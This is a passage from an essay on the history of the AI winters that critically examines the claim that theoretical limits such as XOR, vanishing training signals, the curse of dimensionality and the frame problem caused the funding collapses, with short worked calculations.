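
More time would not have helped the old methods if they ran into limits that theorems describe. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar connect the first winter with the functions that single-layer networks cannot represent, such as XOR, and with the explosive growth of search. They connect the second with the difficulty of training networks of many layers, weak statistical guarantees and the burden of maintaining large sets of rules. The "curse of dimensionality", the growth in the number of examples a method needs as the number of inputs rises, was a problem in both periods.

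Training difficulty is the easiest to see. A multilayer network learns by passing a correction backwards from its output. If every layer multiplies the correction by at most $c$, the layer at the far end of a network with $L$ layers receives at most $c^{L-1}$ of it. With $c = 0.5$ and ten layers, that is

$$0.5^9 \approx 0.002,$$

so the early layers hardly learn. A faster computer leaves this fraction unchanged. Researchers mostly got round the problem between about 2010 and 2016, with different response functions for the simulated neurons, better starting weights and connections that let the correction skip layers.

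The curse of dimensionality is harsher still. For a moderately smooth function of $d$ inputs, and ignoring constants, the number of examples needed to bring the typical error down to $\varepsilon$ is about

$$m = \varepsilon^{-(4+d)/2}.$$

In the worst case, reaching an error of 0.1 takes $10^7$ examples with ten inputs and $10^{52}$ with a hundred. Nobody could ever collect $10^{52}$ examples. Later networks succeeded because real pictures and sentences have a lot of structure that the worst case doesn't assume.

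Rule-based programs also faced the frame problem. A program that reasons about actions may need statements of what each action leaves unchanged, and one natural way of writing them requires one for every pair of action and fact. A hundred actions and a thousand facts would then require 100,000 statements.

The two mathematicians call the resulting fragility necessary but not sufficient for the collapses, because economics, hardware, programming practice, the choice of benchmarks and research communities' habits also shaped events. The same limits existed in 1965 and 1984, when money was plentiful, so they cannot explain why sponsors left when they did.

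Even "necessary" may be too strong. Lisp machines lost their market to cheaper computers, and no theorem was involved. Two of the three limits specific to the second winter apply mainly to neural networks, while most of the money that disappeared had gone to expert systems, special hardware and military projects. Buyers did encounter the burden of maintaining rules, but that limit is the least exact. At DEC, the rules were costly to maintain mainly because the products kept changing.

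Another problem with their definition of a "winter regime" is that, read literally, it would include today's most successful systems. Training a network is still intractable in the worst case, and the classical statistical guarantees are still almost useless for very large networks. The two mathematicians reply that later methods mitigated the limits without removing them. That is fair, but it means that nobody could have told from the theorems alone which methods deserved more time.

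Neural networks show how hard that judgement was. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected Rosenblatt's perceptron to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious. Neural networks that developed from it now talk, see and write. Mitchell notes that networks of many layers had existed since the 1970s but needed huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training before they could handle large problems. Rosenblatt seems right about the direction if such a network counts as an improved perceptron, but wrong if he meant the single-layer device he had built, which could never learn XOR. A sponsor who kept funding the work after 1969 would have waited about forty years and had to pay for several more inventions.
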